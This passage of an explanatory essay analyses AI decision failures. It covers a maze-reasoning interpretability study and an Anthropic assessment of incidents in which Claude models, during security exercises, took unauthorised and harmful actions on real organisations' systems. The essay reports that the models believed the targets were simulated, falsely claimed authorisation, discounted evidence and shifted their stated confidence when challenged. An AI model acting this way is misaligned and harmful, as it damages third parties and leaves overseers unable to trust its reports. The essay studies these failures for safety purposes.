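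Some other evidence that useful information went unused is more direct. In a related experiment, the researchers applied the same method to the best possible moves instead of the model's own, and its accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0%. The activations therefore contained enough information to identify the best move almost every time, though the method could be using information that the model doesn't use. In three cases, the model moved into a wall even though it correctly answered, in a separate session, that the way was blocked. Being asked about the wall may have made it look more carefully.

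### Changing the reasoning

Okcu and colleagues also stopped the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move, to see how its decisions formed. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. For some decisions, they also asked it six simple questions at each point about the walls around it, the key and the door. The preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of these changes came with a change in whether any of the six answers was correct. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, all six answers stayed correct.

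Most of these changes of mind therefore didn't come from correcting a mistake about the model's immediate surroundings. But they could have come from beliefs that the questions didn't cover, such as which route to the goal was shorter.

The researchers then altered the reasoning directly. When they gave the model the map from one decision and part of its reasoning from another, it put a probability of 60–67% on the move that matched the borrowed reasoning and 13–17% on the move that matched the map. Adding one sentence that said a different move was correct often changed the model's choice. It did so every time when the model had put less than 70% on the move it would otherwise have made, and 62.5% of the time when the model had put at least 95% on that move. A neutral sentence changed the choice only 9.6% of the time.

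Editing the activations was much less effective. Adding a pattern associated with a particular move produced that move no more often than adding a random pattern did. The information that researchers can read from a model's activations may have little effect on its behavior, or the researchers may have edited the activations in the wrong place.

The text edits show that written reasoning can cause a choice, but they don't fully separate beliefs from the decision rule. A sentence like "up is correct" might change what the model believes about the map, or the model might simply follow the latest suggestion. An edit that changes one fact, such as the position of a wall, would be easier to interpret.

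### Models that treated real systems as simulated

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) uses edits of this kind to investigate real failures of the company's Claude models. During computer-security exercises, the models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access. They did have access because of a configuration error, and in four incidents they took unauthorised and sometimes harmful actions on real organisations' systems.

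In July 2026, Anthropic attributed the three incidents it then knew about mainly to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were part of a simulation. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote. It now blames two faults. The first is *biased reasoning*, which means interpreting evidence selectively in a way that justifies continuing, and which leads to false beliefs. The second is *recklessness*, which means pursuing the task even when doing so could cause harm. This is a fault in an agent's values or in how it takes harm into account.

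False beliefs and a bad decision rule can lead to the same act. Suppose an agent assigns a value of 1 to finishing the exercise and −*H* to harming a real organisation. If *p* is the probability it gives to the target being real, it should continue only when *p* × *H* is less than 1. An agent that discounts the evidence might have *p* = 0.005 and *H* = 100, while a reckless agent might have *p* = 0.5 and *H* = 1.1. Both continue. If better evidence raises *p* to 0.6 for both, the first agent stops, but the reckless agent continues until *p* is above about 0.91.

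Anthropic ran a similar test on the three incidents it studied in depth. Its researchers edited the record of what a model had seen or thought and reran the model from just before an important decision. The percentages in the table are shares of these reruns.

| Model | What it said about the target | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | Signs that the target was real | Went ahead about as often as before |
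| | | A plain statement that the target was real | Never went ahead with its original plan |
| Internal research model | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | Made the company look fictional | Stopped in 0%, compared with 5.5% without the edit |
| | | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | Stopped in 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | A record showing a long-established business | Acted against the target in 67%, compared with 69% without the edit |
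| | | A notice that access was not permitted | Acted against it in 23%, mostly by only reading data |
| | | A note in the instructions that access was prohibited | Acted against it in 0% |

Opus 4.7 is the clearest case of the three. It knew that its target was real, so more evidence of this made no difference, but it falsely believed that it had permission. When the researchers asked, it said in 75% of cases that it had authorisation. When they asked who had authorised it, it always conceded that it had no authorisation. The failure therefore depended on a false belief that one question could correct. Opus 4.7 still deserves some blame, because it questioned its authorisation in only 1.5% of reruns even though the answer would have changed what it should do.

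The internal research model also seems to have acted on a false belief, because its behaviour depended on whether it thought the target was real. But a sentence in its reasoning may have worked like the suggestions Okcu and colleagues added, so the 100% figure doesn't prove that its belief changed. The model also interpreted the evidence in a way that favoured carrying on. When the researchers showed it only unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet, it left those targets alone but always started looking for others that might be simulated.

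The evidence of recklessness is strongest for Mythos 5. When it was about to commit to a harmful plan, adding signs that the target was real raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead about 45% of the time, as we would expect of an agent that stops only when it is nearly certain of causing harm. Telling it plainly that the target was real did stop the original plan, but in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing, so it gave some weight to whether the target was real. Even when it said the target might be real, it may have thought the probability was well below 50%, so we can't tell from the experiment how little it cared about the harm.

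### Whether the evidence was really discounted

Anthropic also has evidence that Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation came from biased reasoning. It showed fresh copies of the model the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time, and the copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described what it was seeing as real in only about 1% of cases. For the research model, the figures were 66% and 31%, though they cover only the period when it was actively debating the question.

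This comparison is only limited evidence against the original model, because that model had been told it had no internet access and had started in an environment that really was simulated. The copies had neither piece of information. Someone with good reason to expect a simulation should interpret an ambiguous sign differently from someone without that background.

But good background reasons can't justify ignoring evidence indefinitely. If a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each new sign is twice as likely if the system is real, ten independent signs make the odds about even. Mythos 5 instead acknowledged possible real-world effects less often as it saw more signs that the systems were real. It acknowledged them in up to 88% of its answers to the researchers' questions shortly after it committed to its plan, later in around 15%, and then in almost none.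 The original instructions can't explain this decline, because they applied from the start.

A fairer test would give a fresh copy the whole record instead of isolated pieces, with no task to finish, and ask it how likely it is that the target was real. If the copy still concluded that the target was simulated, the mistake would probably have come from the evidence and the original instructions. If it concluded that the target was real, the original model's task would be a more likely cause of the bias.

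Other results suggest that Mythos 5 sometimes adjusted its stated beliefs to fit what it was doing. When it admitted that harm was possible and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it went back to claiming certainty in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it gave a 5% probability that the target was real, then lowered this to 1–2% when challenged. It also acknowledged harm more often in a note that the researchers described as private (27% compared with 13%). So we can't simply use its stated credence for *p* in the calculation above. Anthropic also found hints of unspoken doubt in the model's activations, but treats them as weak evidence because its tools for interpreting activations can produce false descriptions.

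There may be a further cause besides a false belief or indifference to harm. A reminder to stay within the limits of the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model had read, but in 40% when the model had taken three more turns since. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found the same pattern in the other two incidents. It resembles the fault in the smallest Gemma model, which repeated whatever it had done most often. If Mythos 5 still remembered the reminder and its reasons for caution, the fault lies in how it used them to choose what to do.

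### Separating bias from recklessness

The two faults may be connected. The model's drive to finish its task may distort its beliefs, as dread of the truth distorted the beliefs of the man who rejected the flood map. Telling such an agent the truth may not help for long, because it will look for a new reason to continue.

Anthropic trained another version of Mythos 5 on more exercises designed to teach appropriate limits, including impossible tasks that earn a reward only if the model accepts failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, this version averaged about 2.8 and the released one about 4.1. The extra training therefore seems to have improved how the model interpreted evidence, as we would expect if its drive to finish tasks was causing the bias. But the training may also have directly taught it to judge evidence better.

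Anthropic also simulated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both of which are newer. In every harmful run, the model wrote that at least part of the situation was fake. This time that was correct, so these runs don't show whether the model would have discounted good evidence that the situation was real.

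A better way to tell the explanations apart would be to change the model's motive but not its evidence. Anthropic did part of this when it told the research model that it could end an impossible task without a penalty. In reruns that started when its original target disappeared, the model always gave up within four turns. In reruns that started when it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time. Researchers could ask fresh copies how likely it is that the target is real, with and without permission to quit. If permission raises that estimate, the wish to finish was distorting the model's beliefs. If the estimate stays the same and the model just stops more often, the wish didn't affect how it read the evidence, and the pressure to finish affected its choice directly.
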